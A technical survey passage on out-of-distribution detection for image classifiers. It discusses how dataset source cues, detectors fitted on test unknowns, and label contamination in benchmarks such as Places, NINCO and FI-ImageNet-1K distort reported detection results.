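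The unknowns are the same in both settings, so the drop of 23 to 29 points comes entirely from adding images of known classes with a changed appearance. On SSB-hard, three of the four methods do slightly worse than guessing. More than half the time, they score a random image from a new ImageNet class as more familiar than one from the enlarged known set. This fits an earlier finding by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky that scores were lower on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C than on images of new classes.

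These figures depend on the classifier as well as the detector. The classifier mislabels many of the shifted images, and full-spectrum AUROC falls when a detector gives them low scores. A network that handled new styles better might improve the result without any change to the detector.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes an even harder test, in which all the known-class images have a changed appearance and the unknowns are new classes from the original ImageNet. A detector that relies on appearance should rate the unknowns as more familiar than the known classes, so a high score on this test is better evidence that the detector responds to class.

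### Classifiers that adapt while in use

Instead of only flagging a change in appearance, a system can try to adjust to it. In test-time adaptation, a network updates some of its parameters on the unlabelled images it receives. A simple method, Tent, makes the network more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions,

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. An update that moves the network's output from the first pair to the second often helps when the image is a corrupted picture of a known class. If the image shows a new class, the same update trains the network to be confident about an input it should reject.

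Open-set test-time adaptation is meant to keep the benefit without this harm, usually by filtering out images that seem unknown before updating the model. Li and Shelhamer tested several such methods on streams with half the images from known classes and half from new ones. They applied the same corruptions to both halves, so a detector could not separate them by noise or blur alone. The table shows some results with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN as the unknown data.

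| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% |
| SoTTA, which updates only on confident predictions | 86.3% | 68.1% |
| Tent with a separate yes-or-no output for each class | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| UniEnt, which raises entropy on images it judges unknown | 84.6% | 87.2% |

Tent and SoTTA improve classification but make detection worse. UniEnt and the separate outputs improve both, so improving one need not worsen the other. Choosing a threshold still involves a trade-off between them. With entropy as the score and the threshold that gives the best average across classification and detection, UniEnt rejects about 90% of the unknown images but accepts and correctly labels only 65% of the known ones. With the threshold that maximises correct labels on known images, the methods reject almost no unknowns.

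The type of unknown affects classification too. Tent reached 87.9% accuracy on a stream with no unknown images, 87.2% when the unknowns came from CIFAR-100, and 85.3% when they came from SVHN. Li and Shelhamer suggest that updates on images similar to the known classes may transfer to those classes, or at least interfere with them less. The effect on detection depended on the method. Tent's AUROC was higher with CIFAR-100 as the unknowns than with SVHN (77.0% against 70.0%), but UniEnt's was lower (81.5% against 87.2%).

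Results on ImageNet were much worse. When separating corrupted ImageNet images from equally corrupted images of related new classes, most methods had an AUROC between 41% and 52%. Of these methods, OSTTA improved accuracy the most, from 18% to 38%, but its AUROC was 43%. The choice of network also mattered considerably. A vision transformer adapted with SAR, a method designed to make updates more stable, reached 54% accuracy and an AUROC of 69% on the same task.

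Li and Shelhamer also paired the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R with uncorrupted photographs of new classes, so that the known classes appeared in an unfamiliar style and the new classes in a familiar one. Most methods again scored between 39% and 57%. One version of SAR fell to 26%, so it usually rated the new classes as more familiar than the known ones. SoTTA reached 78%, although it had been among the weakest detectors on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

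## What a different dataset changes besides the classes

When a CIFAR-10 classifier's detector rejects a house number from SVHN, it may be responding to the digit, which is a new class, or to the look of a small crop from a street-view photograph. Datasets differ not only in what they show but also in image statistics, such as sharpness, colour and compression, which a neural network can use to tell them apart. A detector that relies on the network can therefore score well across datasets without responding to new classes. Finding out whether detectors do this, and how much of a score it explains, takes experiments that separate the effect of the class from that of the source dataset.

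### Guessing the dataset

The classic demonstration that datasets are recognisable is the Name That Dataset game in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). Torralba and Efros trained a linear SVM on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, including ImageNet, Tiny Images and Caltech-256, to predict which dataset an image came from. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

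Much of this is unsurprising, since some of the collections favoured city streets while others favoured the countryside, and some favoured professional photographs over snapshots. To reduce such differences, Torralba and Efros repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five of the datasets. Accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly had side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe, so datasets can differ noticeably even in how they show a single class.

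These differences also affected recognition. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find images containing cars and measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images with cars above the rest. It averaged 53% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27% when they came from different ones. A familiar class can become hard to recognise just because its images come from another dataset, and a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence may then reject those images.

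*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with neural networks and much larger collections. Its main test used YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the web) and DataComp (images from a broad crawl of the web), with a million training images from each. The network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Across all 20 combinations of three datasets from a group of six, accuracy was above 80% in 16 and never below 62%.

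A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the main test, while twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Networks can therefore easily use differences that people barely notice, so choosing unknowns that look similar to the known images is a weak safeguard.

Liu and He also ran a control in which the three "datasets" were random samples of YFCC. With few enough training images, a network could memorise which sample each image came from, but on new images it did no better than guessing. This supports the open-set practice of taking unknowns from held-out classes of the same dataset.

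Most detectors use a network trained for some purpose other than recognising datasets, so it matters whether its features still reveal which dataset an image came from. Liu and He tested this with a network that had been trained on ImageNet without labels and had seen no images from the three datasets. They left its features unchanged and trained only a final linear layer to identify the datasets, which gave 76.2% accuracy. The network had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, so its features may preserve more fine detail than a classifier's.

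### Content or image size?

Researchers disagree about what the networks pick up on. Liu and He argue that the networks detect more than low-level traces such as compression. When they altered both the training and test images with noise, blur or strong colour changes, accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, and it was still 68% when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. Features from a network trained only to tell the three datasets apart were also somewhat useful for classifying ImageNet, reaching 27.7% accuracy against 6.7% for random features.

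In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attribute most of the effect to image size. The datasets' images differ in original size, and resizing them for a network leaves traces that noise and blur may not remove. To test this, they generated 1,000 textures with no recognisable content at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Three networks trained to identify the datasets assigned 75% to 83% of these textures to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned 49% to 57% to CC.

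In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image, enlarged it again, and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences identified the dataset 88% to 89% of the time, slightly better than networks trained on the images themselves. This is less conclusive than the texture result, because the fine detail that shrinking removes can include the outlines of objects. Resizing all images to a smaller intermediate size before the final one lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%, so traces of resizing matter but probably do not explain all of the networks' accuracy.

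They also grouped the images without using the dataset names, based on features from DINOv2, a network trained to give similar features to different crops of one image. The three groups matched the three datasets for only 47% of images, which they take as evidence that the datasets barely differ in meaning. But a linear classifier trained on the same features identified the dataset for 67% of images. The features evidently contain more information about the source than the grouping shows, though some of it may not concern meaning.

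Either explanation is a problem for OOD detection. A different image size doesn't make an object's class new, and neither does a plain white background, which Liu and He's participants noticed was common in DataComp. The standard tests may contain similar traces, since several of the unknown datasets for CIFAR-10 consist of shrunken photographs.

### A warning about the benchmarks

In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) applied this concern to OOD detection early on. They argued that low-level statistics are enough to separate CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of single objects, from noise, house numbers or scenes. TinyImageNet also shows objects, but it has its own quirks from how its images were collected and selected. They suggested that some of the field's progress might come from recognising such quirks, and showed that very simple baselines did reasonably well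 on the existing tests.

Their alternative was to hold out one class of CIFAR-10 or the similar dataset STL-10, train on the other classes, and test whether the detector flags images of the held-out class, repeating this for every class. They also proposed harder tests on groups of closely related ImageNet classes, such as six kinds of spider. They called the task anomaly detection, but the design is essentially that of open-set recognition.

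Like the later supporters of full-spectrum detection, they wanted classifiers to cope with a different camera or file format. Their paper makes a good case that the standard tests cannot separate sensitivity to new classes from sensitivity to a new source. However, the strong results of simple baselines do not show what the more complex detectors respond to.

### Activations from layer to layer

Wang and colleagues looked for the point in a network where unknown images begin to differ from known ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes, then tested it on new images of those classes, on the other six classes and on other datasets. The network has four main blocks of layers. For each image, they recorded the largest activation (the highest number in the output) of each block and compared the distributions.

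Activations for the held-out CIFAR-10 classes were almost the same as for the known ones in the early blocks and diverged only later. This makes sense because early layers respond mainly to edges and textures, which differ little between CIFAR-10 classes, while later layers combine them into features that separate the classes. For SVHN, the activations already differed in the early blocks. Its image statistics are very different from CIFAR-10's, and this affects the network before any layer has class-specific features.

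In the later blocks, however, SVHN became more similar to the known images. A detector that uses early layers could therefore benefit more from SVHN's unusual appearance than one that uses only the final outputs, as MSP does. The experiment reduces each image to one number per block, so it cannot show how much of a detector's AUROC comes from the difference in source. Measuring that requires unknown images that belong to new classes but come from the same source as the known ones.

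### ImageNet-OOD: new classes from the same source

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD for this purpose. All the candidate classes came from the full ImageNet database, so their images went through the same collection process as those of ImageNet-1K. The researchers then removed the candidates whose status was doubtful:

- The 1,000 known classes, and every class above or below one of them in ImageNet's tree. For example, "frozen dessert" can include pictures of ice cream, which is a known class.
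- Every class under "organism", because the tree is unreliable there. It does not list cattle under "herbivore", for instance.
- Classes that could count as known if one reads the known labels more broadly, like the cat in the earlier example of dogs and vehicles.

Choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones took 20 hours, and excluded violas because they look like violins. Removing mislabelled images took another six hours. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors. This careful selection left no classes of animals or plants, so the dataset cannot be used to test the detection of new species.

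With this set, they could compare responses to new classes with responses to new appearances. The images of known classes in a new style came from ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions. Some images are further from ImageNet than others, so they measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network. They then divided each dataset into 100 groups by distance and calculated an AUROC for each group against ordinary ImageNet images.

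More distant images were generally easier to flag. But at similar distances, the energy score, ReAct and ViM (a score that also uses the network's features) were better at flagging ImageNet-R than ImageNet-OOD, so they were more sensitive to a familiar class in an unfamiliar style than to an unfamiliar class in an ordinary photograph. This comparison depends on whether the separate network's distances are comparable for changes in style and changes in class, but it is much better controlled than comparing two whole datasets.

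A photograph of an ostrich illustrates the effect. The classifier recognised it with almost 100% confidence, and four scores, including MSP, ranked it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in slightly, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP ranked it above 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The energy score now ranked it above only 84% of them, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%. One image is little evidence of how often this happens, but here the rankings fell even though the class and the classifier's answer stayed the same.

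The researchers also applied several detectors to five untrained networks with random weights. These networks had no known classes, so the detectors should have done no better than guessing. That was the result on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to flag blurred images as unknown and to rate noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Some scores therefore depend on an image's appearance even when the network has learned nothing about classes, though the test does not show how strongly they do so in a trained network.

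The table shows the AUROCs of several scores for detecting new classes, averaged over 13 trained networks. OpenImage-O comes from a different source than ImageNet. In the last column, the known images are the artistic ones from ImageNet-R.

| Score | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
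| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

On OpenImage-O, the newer scores clearly beat MSP, by 3.3 points for the maximum logit, 4.3 for ViM and 5.5 for ASH. On ImageNet-OOD, these leads shrank to 0.7, 0 and −0.3 points, and none of the eight alternatives tested beat MSP by as much as one point. In the last column, every score did worse than guessing, but MSP did best.

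This suggests that much of the newer scores' advantage on OpenImage-O came from its different source. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two sets of unknowns also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD is harder even for MSP. The maximum logit's small remaining lead is also doubtful, because it ranked the new classes almost exactly as MSP did and gained mainly by giving higher scores to known images that the classifier had mislabelled. That raises the AUROC for new classes but makes the score worse at failure detection.

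### Fitting a detector to one set of unknowns

Some detectors also use examples of unknown images when setting their parameters, so a change in the dataset that supplies those examples can affect them more directly. Torralba and Efros found an early form of this problem when they trained systems to tell cars or people from the other images in one dataset, then tested them against other images from all six of their datasets. For three of the datasets, performance fell by about 20%, because a system that can tell cars from the non-car images in one dataset may not be able to tell them from those in another.

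Researchers usually check a fitted detector on unseen images from the same unknown dataset. This catches a detector that has memorised individual images, but not one that has learned to recognise Textures as a dataset, since the new images come from Textures too.

Lee and Kang measured how much this matters. They split the known validation images into halves A and B, and each unknown dataset t into halves t₁ and t₂, then fitted each detector in two ways:

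w(t) = AUROC on B and t₂, after fitting on A and t₁

h(t) = AUROC on B and t₂, after fitting on A and half of every other unknown dataset

When ImageNet is the known dataset and Textures is the unknown one, w(t) comes from a detector fitted on some of the Textures images. The detector for h(t) is fitted on images from SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, but none from Textures. Both detectors are tested on the same images. Lee and Kang call the difference w(t) − h(t), averaged over the unknown datasets, the inflation.

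The table gives averages over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. "Usual" is w(t) in every row except the second, where the constant comes from a single validation dataset that the benchmark designates.

| What researchers fit on unknown images | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
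| One constant, on the designated validation set | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| One constant, on the tested dataset | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| A linear combination of 13 summary numbers | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| A linear combination of all the network's features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, a linear fit on all the features reaches an AUROC of 98.91%, but only 91.65% when the fit excludes the tested dataset. That is still 2.5 points better than fitting nothing, so part of the fit generalizes, but about three quarters of the apparent gain disappears. On CIFAR-100, excluding the tested dataset lowers the AUROC from 94.51% to 74.70%, which is six points worse than fitting nothing.

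The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the ImageNet detector accepted 5% of unknowns in the usual test but 35% when the dataset was new to it. On CIFAR-100 the share rose from 26% to 80%. A team that set its safety margins from the usual figure would greatly underestimate how many unknowns the detector accepts.

The constant in the table balances an image's distance from the nearest class centre in feature space against the variance of its distances from all the centres. Choosing it on the designated validation set caused no loss on average, but choosing it on each tested dataset inflated results by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Even a single constant can be fitted slightly to the peculiarities of one dataset if researchers tune it on the test data.

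### What the fitted detectors learn

The inflation depended more on the information the detector received than on its number of parameters, so ordinary overfitting does not explain these results well. When Lee and Kang fitted networks of increasing size to the same 13 summary numbers, from 13 parameters to about 540,000, the inflation rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points.

They showed this by giving two detectors an image's distances from all the known class centres. One detector received the distances in class order, so it could learn, say, that images in Textures tend to lie near the class "honeycomb". The other received them sorted by size, which hides each distance's class. The inflation was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100 with distances in class order, compared with 3.1 and 6.8 with sorted distances. It was larger with class order for all 17 networks.

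This makes "dataset identity", Lee and Kang's name for what the detectors learned, broader than cameras and file formats. The linear fit on all features had its largest ImageNet inflation, 15 points, on SSB-hard, whose images come from the same database as ImageNet-1K. On OpenImage-O, which has a different source, the inflation was under 3 points. Part of the difference may be because AUROC has less room to rise on easier datasets. But a different source can hardly explain the inflation on SSB-hard. The fit more likely learned which known classes SSB-hard's unknown classes resemble, and this did not carry over from the other datasets.

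### The gap as a length and an angle

For a linear detector, Lee and Kang derive the gap from the positions of the datasets in feature space. The formula assumes that known and unknown images have the same spread, and it is easiest to follow after rescaling the features so that this spread is 1 in every direction. The displacement of dataset t is the difference between its average features and those of the known images:

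Δₜ = μₜ − μ_known

A linear detector scores images by their position along one direction, w. Its separation d′ is the distance between the average scores of the known and unknown images, in standard deviations, and it equals the part of the displacement that lies along w:

d′ = (w · Δₜ) / ‖w‖

If the detector is fitted on dataset t, the best direction is Δₜ itself, and the separation is its full length, ‖Δₜ‖. If it is fitted on the other datasets, the best direction is their average displacement, weighted by the number of images. When the angle between this direction and Δₜ is θₜ, the separation is only ‖Δₜ‖ cos θₜ. Subtracting gives

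gap = ‖Δₜ‖ (1 − cos θₜ)

In an invented case with two features, the other unknown datasets are displaced, on average, only along the first. SVHN is displaced by 3 along the first feature and 4 along the second, for a total displacement of 5. A detector fitted on SVHN uses both features and reaches a separation of 5, while one fitted on the other datasets uses only the first and reaches 3. The cosine between the two displacements is 3/5, so the formula gives the same gap, 5 × (1 − 0.6) = 2. SVHN shares the displacement along the first feature with the other unknowns, but the displacement along the second is peculiar to it.

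Lee and Kang show why the angle matters as much as the length by comparing two linear detectors with 13 parameters each. One used the 13 summary numbers, none of which reveals which known class an image is near. The other used 13 random combinations of the network's features, which can reveal this.

| Input to the detector | Length | Cosine | Gap from the formula | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
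| 13 summary numbers | 1.61 | 0.891 | 1.61 × 0.109 = 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 13 random combinations of features | 0.55 | 0.403 | 0.55 × 0.597 = 0.33 | 0.41 |

The measured inflation in AUROC was 1.9 points for the summary numbers and 10.9 for the random combinations, even though the unknowns are almost three times as far from the known images in the summary numbers. The inflation is smaller there because different unknown datasets lie in nearly the same direction from the known images. In the random combinations, each dataset lies in its own direction, so a fit on the others helps much less.

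Across a wider set of 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured gaps, although the measured gap ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the predicted one. The formula needs only the images used for fitting, so researchers can estimate the gap before running a hold-out test.

Fitting on more datasets reduces the inflation, because their average displacement depends less on any one of them. For the detector that read distances in class order, the inflation on ImageNet fell from 13.7 points with one other dataset to 8.3 with four. It was still falling when the benchmark ran out of datasets.

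### Where the result applies

These losses apply to detectors fitted on unknown images. Lee and Kang tested only linear fits and small networks on top of existing classifiers, not outlier exposure, which trains the classifier itself on stand-ins for unknowns. MSP and other scores that need no fitting have no inflation by definition, so inflation is not a reason to dismiss their cross-dataset results.

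But a score with zero inflation does not necessarily respond to new classes. The hold-out test still compares known images from one dataset with unknowns that mostly come from others, so a detector can benefit from any cue that separates ImageNet from all of them, such as how its photographs were chosen. The energy score has no parameters fitted on unknowns, yet zooming in lowered its ranking of the ostrich. For such scores, a comparison like the one between OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD is more informative, because it tests whether an advantage remains when the new classes come from the original source.

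## Overlapping labels, and unknowns found inside the known dataset

OOD tests depend on the supposed unknowns really being unknown, and comparing class names cannot guarantee this. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined the datasets most often used as unknowns for ImageNet-1K. In three of them, more than half of the images showed something from an ImageNet-1K class. This label contamination lowers the scores of detectors that correctly treat these images as known.

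The audit counted an image as unknown only if it contained no object from a known class, even in the background, which is stricter than a rule based on labels.

### How known classes get in

Sometimes a class treated as unknown is a known class under another name, or part of one. The version of Places used in these tests has 50 scene classes that its compilers chose as absent from ImageNet-1K. These include "hayfield" and "cornfield", although "hay" and "corn" are ImageNet-1K classes. Most of the "underwater" pictures show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are also known classes. In another dataset, "organ pipe" is labelled unknown although "organ" is a known class.

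Excluding every class above or below a known one in ImageNet's tree catches only some of these cases. The tree comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The class "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, but its pictures mostly show German shepherds, a known class.

In other cases the label is outside the known classes, but the picture also contains an object from one of them. A table knife lies next to a plate, the pattern "striped" in Textures often appears on a zebra, and a photograph of the sky includes an airplane. Scene datasets are especially prone to this because a wide view includes many objects, and ImageNet-1K covers a large share of the common ones.

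To measure the problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each dataset, leaving out the few they could not decide on.

| Source of supposed unknowns | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy ImageNet classes | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard ImageNet classes | 41.6% |
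| ImageNet-1K-OOD (random classes from the full ImageNet) | 32.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

The two cleanest sets were OpenImage-O, which people had checked image by image, and the iNaturalist set, which contains only selected plant species. Few ImageNet-1K classes are plants.

### How a correct detector loses points

Suppose a test has 100 images labelled unknown, but 60 of them show a known object, about the same share as in Places. Two detectors each use a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary known images. The better one recognises known objects as easily in the background as in the foreground and rejects all 40 real unknowns. The weaker one often misses known objects in the background and accepts some of the real unknowns.

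| Detector | Accepted, of 60 images with a known object | Accepted, of 40 real unknowns | Reported FPR@95 | Correct FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 57 | 0 | 57% | 0% |
| Weaker | 30 | 8 | 38% | 20% |

The weaker detector appears to win by 19 points. In general, if a share c of the supposed unknowns is contaminated, the detector accepts a share a of those images, and its correct false positive rate is f, then

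reported FPR = c × a + (1 − c) × f

As a detector recognises more of the contaminated images, a rises, and so does the reported figure. Contamination also lowers AUROC. If the contaminated images score just like ordinary known ones, a perfect detector ranks them correctly only half the time, so its AUROC here would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found real examples of this reversal. In a picture of a flying fox (a large bat), a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which are a known class, and the test counted this as an error. An older network, ResNet-50, wrongly labelled the same picture "squirrel monkey", but its low confidence led to a rejection, which the test counted as a success.

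Removing the contaminated images changed the results considerably. The table gives FPR@95 for a vision transformer under each of two scores. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction.

| Unknowns | MSP, before cleaning | MSP, after | Mahalanobis, before | Mahalanobis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
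| Places | 59.5% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | 66.2% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

On Places, the two scores were nearly equal before cleaning and eight points apart afterwards. Contamination had therefore made both scores look worse and hidden most of the Mahalanobis score's advantage.

### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult test set without looking at the images, because a program good enough to filter them would already be the detector the test is meant to challenge. They built a replacement by hand, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with images from 64 classes, 35 of them from the Species dataset.

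For each class, they first used dictionary definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia to decide whether it was really new. They read the known labels broadly. For example, the ImageNet-1K entry for orangutans gives the scientific name of the Bornean species but also includes the general name "orangutan", so they would not count a Sumatran orangutan as unknown. They then looked at every image, with a classifier's five most likely ImageNet-1K classes displayed as a reminder, and removed any that showed, or might have shown, even part of a known object.

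A vision transformer pretrained on the full ImageNet had an average FPR@95 of 51.9% on NINCO's classes with MSP and 27.5% with the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis results varied widely between classes. The detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network tends to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confuses with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for each class.

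They also tested detectors on simple artificial images. The Mahalanobis score, applied to a pretrained ConvNeXt network, accepted every plain black image as known. A failed camera can easily produce black frames, so a detector that does well on carefully checked photographs can still miss unknowns that matter.

NINCO's classes were chosen by hand and every doubtful image was dropped, so it contains fewer borderline cases than a camera in use would capture. It allows a fairer comparison of detectors than the older datasets, but error rates on it are not estimates of how often a detector will fail in practice.

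### Unknown images among the known ones

Some of the images that count as known are mislabelled too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 images of ImageNet-1K's validation set, which normally supplies the known images in these tests. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any ImageNet-1K class.

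Unknown images in the known set distort the threshold. Suppose 38 of 1,000 images labeled as known are actually unknown, and a good detector gives them the lowest scores. A threshold that accepts 950 of the 1,000 then rejects only 12 of the 962 images that are actually known. It therefore accepts almost 99% of known images instead of 95%, and because it is lower, it also accepts more unknown images.

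Relabelling is uncertain too. The seven annotators had training but were not wildlife experts. In an earlier case study by the same group, annotators accepted or incorporated the AI model GPT-4o's answer in about half of the difficult cases where it disagreed with them. Volkov and colleagues also had to decide how small an object to label. They began by labelling everything visible, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so they limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. NINCO's rule against even partly visible known objects presumably has the same difficulty.

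Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, used these errors to build a benchmark, FI-ImageNet-1K. They started with 2,597 validation images that the relabelling had left without a class, and checked them in three stages:

- Two annotators judged each image separately as unknown, known or ambiguous. To call it unknown, they had to name what it showed and find no known object anywhere in it.
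- The researchers compared the two verdicts and accepted those that agreed.
- A third annotator joined the first two to discuss the remaining images. If all three could not agree, the image counted as ambiguous.

The annotators had five kinds of evidence: a description by the AI model GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes that another model rated as most similar, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one.

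| Earlier annotators' verdict | Images | Confirmed as unknown | Known object found | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1K class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The new check found a known class in 197 of the 474 images that earlier annotators had judged to contain none. People, too, evidently find it difficult to decide that none of 1,000 classes applies.

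The 655 confirmed images show 522 classes. More than half are closely related to the class on the original label, such as a tayra (a South American relative of the weasel) labelled "weasel", or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Others are stranger, such as a picture of a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

### Much harder than earlier tests

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 detection scores each. The table shows the results for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer and the most accurate of the eight on the corrected ImageNet labels. For each set of unknowns, it gives the FPR@95 of the best-performing score. The last column uses the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned.

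| Unknowns | FPR@95, full dataset | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | already checked |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | already checked |
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| FI-ImageNet-1K | 65.0% | already checked |

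Even the best detector for EVA02-L accepts almost two thirds of FI-ImageNet-1K. A much larger network, DINOv3-7B, does only slightly better at 64.4%, and none of the 22 other classifiers tested beats that. The result's standard error is about two points, while the gap to the hardest earlier dataset is 17 points, or 29 with the cleaned sample, so the small number of images does not explain the result.

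The easy and hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark also look almost equally difficult until images containing known objects are removed. The cleaned samples are small, at 151 and 208 images, but they suggest that earlier comparisons of the easy and hard classes understated how much closeness in meaning to the known classes affects difficulty.

The unknown and known images in FI-ImageNet-1K went through the same collection process, so a detector has little chance to exploit differences in source. The unknown images also resemble the known classes unusually closely, because of how ImageNet was labeled. Its creators searched the web for pictures of each class and then had people check the results. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), those people only had to confirm a single proposed label, not choose among several. Every unknown image had thus passed as a known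 class before anyone noticed the error, so the benchmark's difficulty cannot be attributed to the shared source alone.

The new classes in ImageNet-OOD also come from ImageNet, but EVA02-L accepts only 18.8% of its images. A shared source alone evidently does not produce an acceptance rate as high as 65%. However, ImageNet-OOD contains no animals, which make up 58% of FI-ImageNet-1K, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resemblance. A better test would add images from another source that people had also mistaken for ImageNet-1K classes.

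The difficulty may also come from mislabelled training images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* notes that ImageNet's training images went through the same procedure as its validation images, so they probably contain similar mistakes. If some of the training pictures labelled "weasel" show tayras, the network has learned to call a tayra a weasel. Tayras are then in the training data even though they have no label of their own, and a detector that accepts one is following what the network learned.

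### When the known classes are a list of names

A vision-language model makes the known set much easier to change. It learns from images paired with text and converts both into lists of numbers that it can compare. The user supplies a list of known class names, and the model picks the name most similar to the image. The model needs no training on those classes, so adding "tayra" to the list makes tayras known.

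Let h be the list of numbers for an image and t the list for a name, each scaled to length 1. Their product h · t measures how similar they are, and the name receives a weight of

a(t) = exp(h · t / 0.01)

Because similarity is divided by 0.01, an increase of just 0.02 multiplies the weight by about 7.4. The simplest detection score, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies MSP to names by dividing the largest weight by the sum of the weights of all the known names.

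MCM compares an image only with the known names, so it can be confident just because the alternatives are worse. A method called NegLabel adds negative names, which stand for things outside the known set. Its score is

score = total weight of known names / total weight of known and negative names

In a hypothetical example, the known names are "weasel" and "lynx", and a photograph of a tayra has similarities of 0.28 and 0.22 to them. MCM gives the image a score of 99.8%, so the detector accepts it. Adding "harbour" as a negative name, with a similarity of 0.10, leaves the NegLabel score at almost 100%. Adding "tayra", with a similarity of 0.30, reduces it to 12%. A negative name helps only if it fits the image about as well as the known names do.

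NegLabel normally takes its negative names from WordNet and keeps those least similar to the known class names, so it is more likely to choose "harbour" than "tayra". Rozumnyi and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.4 for 20 things that people could easily confuse with each known class, which produced about 19,600 near siblings. They also tested the correct names of the unknown classes to find the limit of what better names could achieve. The table gives FPR@95 averaged over eight vision-language models.

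| Unknowns | WordNet names | Near siblings | Both | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | not tested |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| FI-ImageNet-1K | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

On FI-ImageNet-1K, the near siblings lowered the error rate by 16 points compared with the WordNet names, and the correct names lowered it by another 45. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models already represent the images well enough, and that the difficulty is finding the right negative names. Asking for more siblings did not close the gap, as the error rate levelled off at 20 to 40 names per class and rose slightly when they used every generated name.

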